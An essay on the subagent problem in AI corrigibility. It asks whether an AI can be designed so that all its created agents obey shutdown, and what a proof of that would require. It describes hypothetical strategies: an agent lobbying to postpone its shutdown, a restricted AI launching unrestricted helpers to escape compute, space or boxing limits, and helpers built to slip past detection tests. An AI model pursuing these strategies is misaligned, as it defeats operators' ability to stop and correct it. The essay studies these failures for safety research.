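# Can a safe AI be designed to create other agents only under constraints, and what would prove it?

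## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

An AI system that lets people switch it off can still start another system that does not. Suppose an AI manages deliveries for a warehouse, and its designers built it to stop when an operator presses a button and never to interfere with the button. The AI rents a server and starts a second program there, with the instruction to keep deliveries moving. When the operator later presses the button, the AI stops as designed, but the second program has no button and continues the deliveries. The forum post *The subagent problem is really hard* observes that turning off the original achieves little once its helpers exist, because someone then has to control or shut down the helpers as well.

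AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts shutdown or correction from the designated people and does not try to prevent or cause it. On a narrow reading, the warehouse AI meets this definition, but its helper clearly does not. The question is whether anyone can design an AI so that every agent it creates, and every agent those agents create in turn, stays within the same constraints, and what would prove that such a design exists. Most of the relevant theory uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to act for reward.

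### Agents, rewards and a car factory

An agent is a system that chooses actions according to how well they serve a goal. It acts, receives an observation from its environment, and acts again, as Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward is a number that scores a single step, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. If the agent's observations reveal the full state of the environment, the model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step.

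Most models also weigh early rewards more heavily than late ones. They use a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed. The agent maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward for the present step. A smaller γ shifts the weight towards immediate rewards (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026), and at γ = 0 only the present reward counts.

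*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) uses a simple example of an agent that runs a car factory. The agent can build ten cars in each time step. An electric car always earns a reward of 1. A petrol car earns 2 until the public presses a "stop petrol car production" button, and −2 afterwards. If the agent does nothing to influence them, people press the button at the end of step six. The best plan is then to build petrol cars for six steps, earning 20 a step, and electric cars from then on, earning 10 a step.

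Holtman then adds an action that lets the agent build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later button press. Suppose one round of lobbying delays the press by one step. If the agent lobbies in step six, it builds one fewer car and loses a reward of 2, but its reward in step seven rises from 10 to 20. With γ = 0.9, the gain of 10 counts as 9, so the agent gains 7 overall. With γ = 0.1, the gain counts as only 1, so the agent loses 1 overall. Nobody told this agent to protect itself from the button. Holtman's simulated agent obeys the button once people press it, but lobbies to postpone the press whenever lobbying has any effect.

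The two discount factors give different behaviour from identical rewards, so this report uses "goal" to mean the reward function and the discount factor together, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) does.

A Markov decision process does not represent created agents separately from the rest of the environment. Holtman's model defines the set of actions very broadly, as every command sequence the agent could send to any machine or sub-agent that might ever exist. Everything else, including the public, the weather and any agent the first one builds, goes into the transition probabilities. Creating an agent is then an ordinary action, and whatever the new agent does later is a change in the environment. This keeps the proofs compact, but the model does not by itself specify which actions create an agent. Hudson assumes a known set of actions that create the wrong kind of agent, and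 leaves the general definition to later work.

### Subagents, successors and descendants

A subagent is an agent that another agent brings into operation to work for it, like the program on the rented server. A successor is an agent built to replace its maker. By this definition, an AI that rewrites its own code and restarts has built a successor, even though the new version runs on the same machine under the same name. Hudson makes the same distinction and calls both kinds, along with any agents they create in turn, "secondary agents". A plainer term is descendant, which means any subagent or successor, at any generation, in the chain that starts from one agent.

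"Subagent" can also mean a part of a single mind. One reader's comment under the forum post uses it this way, saying that people consist of subagents, meaning mental modules and decision processes. The question here is about created agents, not parts of a mind. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that belong to the world they act on, calls the inner problem subsystem alignment. The concern is that an agent searching for a good plan may produce, perhaps by accident, a process inside its own reasoning that pursues something else. The two meanings can overlap. One of the survey's examples is a sub-agent that an agent starts in order to make money, and if that sub-agent runs as a separate program, it is also a subagent in the sense used for the warehouse.

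### The five requirements

The standard statement of what a designer should want comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their setting is an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers have a normal goal for the agent, which they do not fully trust, and a separate description of what shutting down means. They want to combine the two into one utility function (a score that the agent tries to make as high as possible) that meets five requirements:

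1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause the press in some other way.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Preventing shutdown and causing it need separate clauses because fixing one problem tends to create the other. Hudson illustrates this with an agent that must reach a target on a grid, where its route crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. Given only this goal, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designers penalise refusal, the agent detours to a button that disables the requests. If they reward acceptance instead, it goes out of its way to trigger extra requests.

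Requirement 4 concerns inheritance, the passing of a safety property from an agent to every agent it creates. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, labels it "corrigible progeny". Read literally, it requires created agents to obey shutdown commands but leaves open whether they must also care what they create. A warehouse AI could meet this literal requirement by starting an obedient helper that then starts a disobedient one. Soares and colleagues clearly meant more than this, since in their informal account a corrigible agent creates only corrigible agents, and being corrigible includes preserving the programmers' control. Hudson defines the stronger version formally, calling a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives an incentive to create have recursively corrigible goals. Because the definition refers to itself, it covers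 the first agent, the agents it has reason to create, the agents those have reason to create, and so on.

Inheritance is also in tension with requirement 5, because making sure that a helper obeys the button takes time and computing power that the agent could have used for its normal goal. Soares and colleagues ask how much time and computing power an agent should devote to this, and do not settle on an answer. They point out that "whatever it takes" is a bad answer, because the agent might then devote large amounts of resources to repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

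In 2015 the four authors knew of no proposal that met all five requirements, and the utility functions they analysed failed on inheritance. Since then, Holtman has reported agents that satisfy all five within his own model, provided the universe contains nothing hostile enough to break the safety layer. Nayebi claims to meet them with five separately ranked goals, but when the agent has to learn those goals approximately, the guarantee becomes a bound on the probability of a violation. Hudson covers inheritance through an extension that relies on the assumed set of agent-creating actions. These claims concern three different models, so they cannot simply be combined, and Nayebi describes earlier proposals as only partial. Meeting all five requirements is also not always enough, since Holtman mentions a case from his own later work in which an agent provably satisfies every requirement and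 is still less corrigible than one would like.

Much of the recent literature has dropped inheritance from the problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a leading formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which agents must shut down when someone presses the button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. In his own version, Thorstad sets aside the preservation of control as the system changes. Narrowing a hard problem this way is reasonable, but a solution to the narrower problem could still leave the warehouse with an obedient AI and a disobedient helper.

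### Robust delegation

Demski and Garrabrant approach created agents more generally, by contrasting a person playing a video game with an agent that is part of the world it is trying to change. The player acts on the game through a controller and is never inside it, which is the situation a standard Markov decision process describes. An agent inside the world is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, so it can take itself apart, improve itself, or build something better than itself.

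This gives rise to what they call robust delegation, a special kind of principal–agent problem (economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone else to act on your behalf). The maker has power over the new agent because it decides exactly what the agent will be like, but the agent may be much more intelligent, which would give it power over the maker. The maker therefore has to design an agent that will not use its intelligence against it.

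Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why it is hard for an agent to make a helper it can trust. First, the maker, whether a person or a machine, may not understand its own goals well enough to specify them exactly. Second, the point of delegating is to avoid doing all the work oneself. A maker that could predict every move of its helper would have much less use for it, so the maker has to trust an agent whose particular choices it cannot foresee. Formally proving that this trust is justified is a problem in logic with its own obstacles. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difficulty to royal succession, and to keeping an organisation true to its purpose after its founders have gone.

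This problem occurs twice in the warehouse, because the designers delegate to the AI and the AI delegates to its helper. The designers choose only the AI's design, and they must do so before they know what helper it will want. To ensure the helper has the properties they want, they must therefore use the AI's goal or limits on what the AI and its helper can do.

Demski and Garrabrant add that, to an agent inside the world, its future self is just another part of the environment, so building a successor that shares its goals is not deeply different from keeping its own goals the same over time. If they are right, a rule that covers new programs but lets the AI rewrite itself freely leaves out a large part of what it was supposed to cover.

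### No agents, certain goals, certain permissions

The warehouse designers could have tried to prevent the second program in three ways, which are easy to confuse. They could have forbidden the AI to create agents. They could have let it create only agents with certain goals, such as corrigible ones. Or they could have let it create agents with any goals, as long as those agents received only certain permissions, such as access to the delivery schedule but not to a payment account or an outside server.

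A ban on creating agents is the shortest constraint to state, but it needs a definition of "agent" that we don't have. The forum post asks whether a subagent could be a corporation, a thousand pieces of code on different computers that communicate occasionally, or a human being whom the AI has hired or seduced. Its best definition is a reactive intelligence with planning abilities, but it concedes that an AI under that definition would program its helpers not to count as "reactive". A strict ban would also rule out much ordinary work. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI in charge of a construction project that writes the software to run the heavy machinery. It is hard to see how a useful ban would allow that software.

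A constraint on goals permits the machinery software but restricts what it may be built to do. Requirement 4 is a constraint of this kind. It doesn't limit the created agent's capabilities or resources, so safety depends entirely on the agent's goal, and someone has to be able to tell what that goal is. Hudson suggests that in the short term one could approximate the forbidden actions as those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This can be checked, but the check covers only the goal used in training. A network may fail to learn a properly specified goal, which Hudson lists among the reasons for wanting corrigibility.

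A grant is the set of permissions and resources that a surrounding program allows an agent to use, and it applies whatever the agent's goal is. An operator can read a grant line by line, which nobody can yet do with the goal of a large neural network. Soares and colleagues distrusted this sort of restraint as a foundation. They thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", since an agent smarter than its designers might find a way around limits that had looked solid to them. This objection is serious if the grant is the only safeguard and the agent is far more capable than the people who wrote it. It is much weaker if the agent is a helper with modest abilities, or if its goal is acceptable anyway.

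A design can satisfy one of these constraints and violate another. A corrigible helper with full access to the company's accounts may empty them before anyone stops it. Hudson makes the general point that an agent which accepts correction can still do significant damage before it is corrected. A helper with a terrible goal may do no harm for years if it is only allowed to read the delivery schedule, until someone gives it more permissions.

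## Why a restricted AI gains by building an unrestricted one

The warehouse AI started its second program because its goal was deliveries, and the button stopped only one of the two programs that could make them. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility* and was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that almost any limit on an AI leaves it with a similar reason to create another agent. He did so in two short forum posts, *The subagent problem is really hard* in September 2015 and *Tackling the subagent problem* in January 2016. Neither contains a proof, and he called the second preliminary.

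Suppose designers tell an AI to achieve some result using no more than a fixed number of computer cycles. The AI can stay within that limit by using some of its cycles to write a second program that pursues the same result without a limit, then leaving the work to that program. Armstrong notes that limits on energy fail in the same way. An order to stay inside a certain space also fails, because the AI can remain there while something it has built goes elsewhere. An Oracle, an AI that people seal off from the world and use only to answer questions, can stay in its box and plan an unboxed copy of itself.

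Whatever an AI's goal is, making more agents with that goal is almost always a good way to serve it. AI safety researchers call something a convergent instrumental goal if it is useful for nearly any final goal, as money is for people. Armstrong thinks a powerful subagent, meaning an agent the AI creates to serve its goal, is in a sense the ultimate example. The AI also has no reason to shut the subagent down later. Even if its designers gave it a reason to shut itself down, that reason doesn't extend to the subagent.

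### Satisficers

One might hope to avoid these problems with a less ambitious AI, such as a satisficer, which is satisfied once its expected utility reaches a set level, whereas a maximiser always looks for more. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips, which is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten.

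He argues that the expected value of a satisficer's utility U is at least as high with a U-maximiser in the world as with an otherwise equal U-satisficer. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. He makes an exception for worlds where other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers. So a satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its target can turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out the strategy. One reader pointed out that denying the satisficer access to its own code wouldn't help, since it could build a separate maximiser.

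This shows that a maximiser would be good enough for the satisficer, but not that the satisficer would choose to make one. Another reader, BruceyB, gave a case in which it must. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, he offers her 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would wait for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she can reach her target only by becoming a maximiser.

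The example depends on how one defines a satisficer. A critic in the same discussion put the cut-off in the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth have no value and Sally has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and that it might use up the universe obsessively counting its paperclips. The two agreed that their remaining disagreement was mostly about words. A reader raised a more practical worry, because he or she thought the easiest way to reach a modest target is often to build a helper that gathers resources without limit. Such a helper would keep gathering them after the satisficer had its nine paperclips.

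### What the argument assumes

A restricted AI gains by building an unrestricted helper only if the limit applies to the AI itself and not to everything that results from its actions. The AI must also be able to build the helper without breaking the limit, and it must expect the helper to serve the goal well enough to be worth building.

The warehouse AI may need little confidence in a helper to gain by building one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its computing budget covers 100 deliveries and that writing a helper would use half of it, leaving enough for 50. A helper with no budget limit would make 1,000. If the helper works as intended with probability p and otherwise does nothing, building it yields more deliveries on average when 50 + 1,000p > 100, or when p is above 5%. If a faulty helper would instead make the company lose 500 deliveries, p has to exceed about 37%. An AI that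 can't tell whether its helpers will share its goal therefore has a real reason to hold back only if it expects a bad helper to do damage by the AI's own standards.

The AI may also be unable to build the helper. A reader of *The subagent problem is really hard* remarked that humans are powerful minds who have found it very hard to make subagents in the form of AI. The replies were that humans would be much better at it if they could copy and edit their own brains, and that a world with one AI will have plenty of tools for making others. Designers could hide the AI's source code from it, but this adds one more thing that can fail. The boxed Oracle is a weaker case than the others here, because a plan for an unboxed copy is harmless until someone outside acts on it.

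If the designers could make the limit cover everything that results from the AI's actions, the helper's computing would count against the AI's budget and the advantage would be gone. They would then need a way to decide which later events result from the AI's actions, which is the approach impact penalties take.

### A definition with holes

A rule against creating subagents, the obvious fix, would have to settle whether the AI has created one in the borderline cases of the employee, the company and the scattered code. The employee existed before the AI hired her and has her own goals, the company may consist entirely of people who don't know the plan, and perhaps no single piece of the code can plan anything. Armstrong adds two stranger cases. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer. An idea that spreads through the human population might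 turn everyone into the AI's subagents without the AI building anything.

Armstrong defined subagents as reactive planners and gave a test for detecting them. A meteor heading for Earth should have a large effect on the future. If it has little effect because something noticed it and pushed it aside, a reactive planner was probably at work. But an AI could program its helpers so that this test wouldn't detect them. The lack of a general definition of an agent also leaves room for scenarios in which, for example, an alien agent on an asteroid will take over the solar system if, and only if, it detects no subagent on Earth. If an AI could exploit such a loophole, the rule might have the reverse of its intended effect.

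Armstrong argues that an imperfect definition of "subagent" is worse than most vague rules because it gives the AI an excuse to create a subagent that falls just outside it. Suppose, in his example, that designers avoid the word and instead require that the AI would have little influence on the world if it stopped. This gives the AI a reason to build powerful helpers that will carefully undo their earlier influence if anyone destroys the AI. Building them meets the requirement, even though the requirement seems to rule out helpers that carry on alone.

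An earlier post in the same series, *Detecting agents and subagents*, tries to identify agents without defining agency. It considers a slice of space and time around the moment when someone switches on a superintelligent AI, and treats as the agent whichever part would be most valuable to know about, or to change, for predicting or steering the future. If this "importance" later drops sharply in one place and jumps to another, the agent has probably created a subagent. An AI could try to obscure where the importance lies by computing a scrambled number from the position of every atom in the solar system and acting on the result, which would make every atom important. To counter this, the post proposes a comparison with a world that lacks the AI, where the atoms' positions don't matter.

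A reader objected that this really defines powerful things, and Armstrong later conceded that it is better at detecting influential decisions than subagents. The difference hardly matters for a superintelligence that is starting to reshape the sky, but it does matter in the warehouse, where a designer would like to know about the second program while it is still small.

### The robot and the hundred doors

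In 2016 Armstrong tried a different feature of agents, their ability to process information and make decisions. In his example, an imaginary AI called Clippy wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors. Opening any door permanently seals the others. Clippy is about to go to sleep, a few seconds before an announcement reveals the right door. Before sleeping, Clippy can program a simple robot that has a sound recorder.

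The robot succeeds 100% of the time if it can process the announcement, but only 1% of the time if it can't, because it then goes to a random door. Without opening the robot up, we can use the gap between these success rates as evidence about what happens inside it.

Armstrong then adds a human guard who tries to keep the robot from the doors. With a neutron bomb, the robot can kill the guard without looking for him. With a cannon, it has to find out where he stands. With neither, it has to bargain with him, trick him or seduce him, which takes far more processing. One could build a scale by varying the guards, the weapons and the other agents present. It would run from a fixed action, such as picking a random door, at the bottom to Clippy moving into the robot and controlling it completely at the top. Armstrong hoped that such a scale could define when an effective subagent exists, but he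 thought the idea would probably fail without something more.

There are good reasons to share his doubt. Picking one door out of a hundred takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information. A voice-controlled lift can process that much, so a device that nobody would call an agent could get a perfect score on the doors. The score also depends on when the thinking happens. If Clippy had learned the location before going to sleep, it could have written the door number into the robot, which would then succeed every time without processing anything. An AI that is good at prediction could work out most of its helper's moves in advance and launch a helper that appears to follow a fixed script.

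The scale also doesn't measure destructiveness. The neutron bomb reduces the processing the robot needs, so the most destructive robot gets the lowest score. One of the readers who discussed satisficers had a similar case in mind, a self-copying paperclip factory that is extremely dangerous despite being nowhere near a maximiser. The scale doesn't measure obedience either. The warehouse designers care whether a robot stops when someone presses a button, but a robot that ignores the button would find the paperclip just as often as one that obeys it.

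### Whether later definitions of agency close the gap

Armstrong had no formal definition of an agent. Researchers have since proposed several, and the most relevant is in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change its size if the pipe were wider.

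Kenton and colleagues' simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and 0.3 if it goes left. If an experimenter swaps the cheese probabilities and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. To check that the mouse switches because of the consequences, the experimenter also cuts the link between its choice and where it ends up. An agent should then stop responding to changes in where the cheese is likely to be. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm and prove that, under five assumptions, it correctly identifies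 the decisions, the goals and which agent each belongs to.

Clippy's robot isn't an agent by the causal definition if it has a fixed program that listens for a number and goes to that door. It would still go to the door it heard if the announcement began to name a door without a paperclip. Yet it gets a perfect score on Armstrong's test. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat, and of most policies produced by reinforcement learning once training has ended: none is an agent by itself. They do count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, and likewise the policy together with its training. This sensibly explains where the goal-directedness comes from, but it causes a problem for a ban. If the ban covers only the finished helper, the warehouse AI may launch anything whose policy stays fixed after launch. If it covers the helper together with the process that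 made it, that process includes the warehouse AI, which was already an agent.

Helpers that share their maker's goal cause a more direct problem. Kenton and colleagues test their algorithm on a game in which a human and a robot have the same utility function, and it assigns all the decisions to a single agent. They acknowledge that this is wrong and that the case breaks one of their assumptions, and they hope to fix it. But Armstrong was worried about an AI whose helper has exactly the same goal, and this result suggests the algorithm would treat the two as one agent.

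The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. In the discussion under Zac Kenton's forum summary (2022), Ryan Carey argued that applying the definition to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy, and that the paper mostly shows how hard it is to identify agents. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that repeated interactions give a natural way to sort the variables, and that he saw the work's main value as conceptual. He also wanted a notion of "proper agents", which don't merely inherit their agency from a designer, but said his thoughts on this were half-developed. That notion seems closer to what a rule about created agents would need.

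*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It argues that whether a system is an agent always depends on prior choices about where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. The argument is philosophical and has no formal proof. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing, with agency possible only in the highest. If the proposal is right, a ban on everything in that class would cover every agent, along with an unknown number of harmless programs, since a system in that class may not be an agent.

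For the company and the scattered code, the best available tool is *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026). It treats a group as a single agent when viewing the group's joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. One example is a learning system with two parts, an actor that follows advice and a critic that tries to make its advice accurate. The whole system effectively maximises the reward, although neither part does. An AI could in principle assemble a helper in this way from parts that each pass inspection. The definition has to exclude trivial utility functions, since even a rock perfectly maximises a constant and everything would otherwise count as an agent.

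These definitions improve on what Armstrong had, and someone studying a cooperative system in a laboratory could use them. I wouldn't expect them to support a ban, because the proof in *Discovering Agents* requires an experimenter who has picked the right variables and can change how each of them works. Nobody has that kind of access to a program that an AI has hidden on a rented server. How to define an agent is still an open question in more practical work too. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) offers an explicitly informal working definition, on which an agent, unlike an ordinary process, has something that generates policies. It lists the question of which constraints a subgoal should inherit as an unsolved problem.

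### Forbidding the act or removing the reason for it

A designer has options between a total ban on subagents and no restriction at all. Armstrong distinguishes four things a designer could try to control: whether subagents exist, whether the AI can create them, how much influence they have, and how independent they are. To keep them from existing, the designer could require the AI to leave the world undisturbed, or to leave no detectable trace, since a helper would presumably be a trace. To prevent their creation, the designer could restrict the AI to a short list of permitted outputs. This is the easiest of these methods to enforce, but an AI with so few options can't do much of the warehouse's work.

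Control of influence would allow helpers as long as they aren't very important by a measure like the one described above. If the measure has holes, the helpers could exploit them. Control of independence would keep every helper aligned with the original AI, so that a single instruction to "die" could end them all. Armstrong admits that nobody has a well-defined version of that instruction.

In a comment on the 2016 post, Alex Mennen suggested that stopping a superintelligence from creating subagents would be much harder than designing controls that give it no reason to create them. Armstrong said he suspected the same, but that the direct approach still deserved some thought.

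Mennen is probably right. In the warehouse example, the helper was attractive because its computing didn't count against the AI's budget. If the budget covered all the computing that goes into deliveries, whoever does it, the helper's computing would count too, and the AI would use half its budget building the helper. The designers would have to measure computing, which is difficult when an AI has reason to hide some of it, but they wouldn't have to decide whether a company or a pile of rocks is an agent.

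Taking away an AI's reason to build an unsafe helper may not be enough, because the AI may also have no reason to avoid building one. The satisficer, for example, is indifferent between plans that all reach its target, and one of those plans may include building a maximiser. The designers would want building an unsafe helper to be at least slightly worse for the AI than the alternatives. They would also want it to keep building safe helpers, like the software for the construction machinery. The AI's goal therefore has to treat the two kinds of helper differently, which brings back part of the problem of telling them apart. Hudson's proposal, for instance, relies on designers already knowing which actions create the wrong kind of agent.

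## What a proof of existence would have to show

Suppose someone announces a design for the warehouse AI under which every helper, and every helper's helper, obeys the shutdown button. Depending on what exactly the announcement claims, it could be trivially true or impossible. A claim worth proving has roughly this form:

A proof of existence would have to show that at least one design meets two conditions in every environment of a stated class: the design performs at least at a stated level, and it and all its descendants satisfy a stated constraint.

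A proof would have to show that a single design D meets two conditions in every environment E in a class 𝓔. Its expected total reward V(D, E) must be at least v, and both the design and all its descendants in that environment, Desc(D, E), must satisfy a constraint C, such as obeying the button. In symbols, ∃D ∀E ∈ 𝓔: V(D, E) ≥ v ∧ C(D) ∧ (∀X ∈ Desc(D, E): C(X)).

### What each clause keeps out

Without a required performance level, a machine that never does anything is a valid answer. It creates no agents, so it is trivially true that all its descendants obey the button. A low level has much the same problem. If the AI can make 100 deliveries a day by itself and the level is 100, a design that never builds a helper is also valid. The question about created agents is therefore only interesting at a level that the AI can't reach alone.

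It is easy to accidentally set the required level of usefulness too low. Nayebi analyses a one-round game in which an assistant can disable its off switch and act, wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. He proves that corrigibility doesn't guarantee usefulness, since a policy can meet the shutdown requirements and still do more harm than good on average. He also shows that his own design has an expected usefulness of at least zero, provided that the human switches the assistant off whenever that is the better choice and that being off is worth at least zero on average. Under the second assumption, a machine that always switches itself off also meets this bound, so the bound alone doesn't show that Nayebi's agent is any better. His agent is better because it also does as much of its task as its higher-ranked goals allow.

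The class of environments can be too small or too large. Any design passes if the class contains only worlds with no servers to rent and nothing to build with, because an agent there can't create other agents. If the class contains every conceivable world, it includes one where a stronger agent rewrites each new program as it starts, and no design can meet the constraints there. Holtman excludes such worlds by assumption, which is reasonable if a user can check that the assumption holds.

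Impossibility results also depend on the class, because they show that every design fails in at least one environment of the class. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements across a class of environments. In these environments, the agent can switch itself off, permanently replace its rewards with a large constant, or reach states that people consider catastrophic but its reward function scores as positive. The theorem doesn't cover environments where the agent can't tamper with its rewards.

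The order of the quantifiers also matters. The designers must fix the design before they know which environment it will meet. If the claim is only that "for every environment there is a design", they could look at one particular warehouse first and write a script of moves for it, without needing an agent at all.

Finally, defining "descendant" requires defining creation, and *The subagent problem is really hard* gives good reasons to think "descendant" is the hardest word in the claim to define. If hiring someone doesn't count as creating an agent, a design could pass by having people do what its programs are forbidden to do.

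### Existence without a recipe

A constructive proof shows that something exists by giving a method for building it, while a nonconstructive proof shows only that it must exist. For example, in any group of 367 people, at least two share a birthday, because there are only 366 possible dates. The proof doesn't identify those two, but anyone can find them by asking everybody their birthday.

A similar search through AI designs would need a test for safety. Melo, Máximo and colleagues argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. We could therefore have a nonconstructive proof that a safe design exists and still be unable to recognise one. Their constructive alternative is to build AIs from a finite set of operations that are each proven aligned. For those AIs to create agents, one of the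 operations has to be "start another agent", and proving that operation safe is most of the original problem.

Holtman's proofs are also constructive, because he defines particular agents and shows that they satisfy the requirements in his model. Internet forum users have made a much broader, nonconstructive argument against the view that an aligned superintelligence is impossible even in principle. It goes roughly as follows.

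1. People could bring about various states of the world by using their hands and voices. Each of these states has a finite description, so there are finitely many of them.
2. One of these states is at least as good as all the others.
3. Some sequence of human actions leads to it, and a lookup table could list the same actions as outputs.
4. A computer circuit can implement any finite lookup table, so some program brings about the best state.
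5. A program that achieves the best possible outcome counts as a superintelligence.

The last step drew the sharpest objection. A critic parodied it by supposing that someone somehow achieved the best outcome, calling whatever they used "a superintelligence", and declaring the matter proved. People who doubt that aligned superintelligence is possible may believe that the best futures don't contain one. The critic seems right that persuading them would require defining superintelligence independently of the outcome, for example as "more intelligent than any human", and showing that it is compatible with a good outcome.

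Another objection is that a mathematical function can exist even if no machine can implement it. If the world has N possible states, there are 2^N ways to assign a yes or no to each state, which is more than N. So some functions aren't implemented by any state of the world. The argument's defender replied that he claimed only that the function exists. But if no physical machine could implement a suitable function, most people would call that impossibility.

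The lookup table would also be too large to build. A table with a row for every possible 300-bit input, which is less than forty characters of ordinary text, needs about 10^90 rows, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The defender answered that a compact approximation should fit in the world easily and give off less heat than a team of human advisers. This is plausible, since human brains are compact, but the lookup table doesn't prove it.

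Even if the defender could answer all of this, the argument would establish very little about created agents. It picks a table to suit a world whose best outcome is already given, which is easier than finding one table that suits every world. A larger table could handle several worlds if they produced different early inputs, but not if they looked identical until it was too late. The argument also describes a state to be reached, whereas inheritance has to hold at every moment, through every generation. The defender thought the same argument would work for processes, but he didn't explain how. If it does, it shows that good behaviour by a whole line of agents involves no contradiction, provided that people could have produced the same behaviour themselves.

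When the discussion turned to self-modification, one commenter doubted that a program that never modifies itself could be a superintelligence. The defender answered that an AI better than people at everything must also be better at not doing AI research. The commenter eventually agreed that a very capable AI could avoid catastrophe by disabling itself. Such an AI is another example of the inert machine, and it proves the claim only if the performance clause is removed.

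Another commenter sketched a constructive version, in which an AI learns how desirable people would find each state of the world, estimates its own uncertainty, and searches for the best state on pessimistic assumptions. A sceptic compared this to choosing a babysitter by searching every possible arrangement of matter in eight cubic metres of space. Choosing the best of 20 local childminders is fairly safe because it takes only about 4.3 bits of selection, but a search over all arrangements of matter will find something that scores well for reasons nobody thought of. The proposed remedy is to make the AI more pessimistic the wider it searches. The babysitter is a good test case because an AI looking for the best helper to build faces the same choice.

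In a related forum argument, the people who run the world are replaced one at a time by AI copies. The argument depends on one large assumption, that for any person there could be a copy that no test of realistic size can tell from the original. If any replacement changed how things turned out, the rest of the world would have served as a test that told the copy from the person, contradicting the assumption. So the copies would run the world just as the people would have.

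This includes the agents they create, so if human governments had a one in ten chance of building an AI that nobody can switch off, their copies would have about the same chance. The step-by-step replacement argument also has a gap, because differences too small to detect at each step can add up over billions of steps.

A reader of *The subagent problem is really hard* offered an existence proof in the opposite direction, citing humans as powerful minds that struggle to make subagents. In terms of the formal claim, the human case covers a narrow class of environments, those without good tools for building minds, which excludes any world that has already built an AI.

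### Induction over generations

Nobody can inspect every descendant in advance, so a proof will probably use mathematical induction, which has two parts:

- The first agent satisfies the constraint.
- Any agent that satisfies the constraint creates only agents that satisfy it.

If both hold, the constraint passes from the first agent to its helpers and on through any number of generations. The designers only have to check one agent and prove one general rule.

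The rule fails for simple obedience, because an obedient helper can create a disobedient one. Mathematicians usually solve this kind of problem by proving something stronger, and Hudson's recursive corrigibility does this by including the choice of offspring in the property. We can break the definition into levels. An agent has level 0 if it is corrigible, level 1 if it is corrigible and has an incentive to create only agents of level 0, level 2 if it is corrigible and has an incentive to create only agents of level 1, and so on. A recursively corrigible agent has every level. An experiment that follows an AI's helpers for three generations can support a claim about level 3 at most, so no finite experiment can replace the general rule.

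A proof by induction must also show that its assumptions about the environment still hold for every later generation, because each descendant works in a world that its ancestors have changed. If the proof assumes that nothing in the world can break the safety layer, it must show that no descendant will build something that can, or provoke an outsider into building it.

It also matters who proves the second part. The designers may be able to prove it once, from outside, but an agent that must itself prove its successor safe is constrained by Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

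### What an imperfect step costs

With learned goals, the second part will hold only with some probability. Suppose each creation has a 0.1% chance of producing an agent that violates the constraint, independently of the others. Over 1,000 creations, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To bring this down to 1%, the violation rate per creation has to fall to about one in 100,000.

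How much a failure matters depends on where it occurs. Suppose the warehouse AI builds ten helpers, each of those builds ten more, and each of those builds another ten. The chance of at least one failure among the last thousand is 63%, but each failure there affects only one agent. A failure among the first ten is much less likely, at about 1%, but the proof would no longer cover that helper's 110 descendants.

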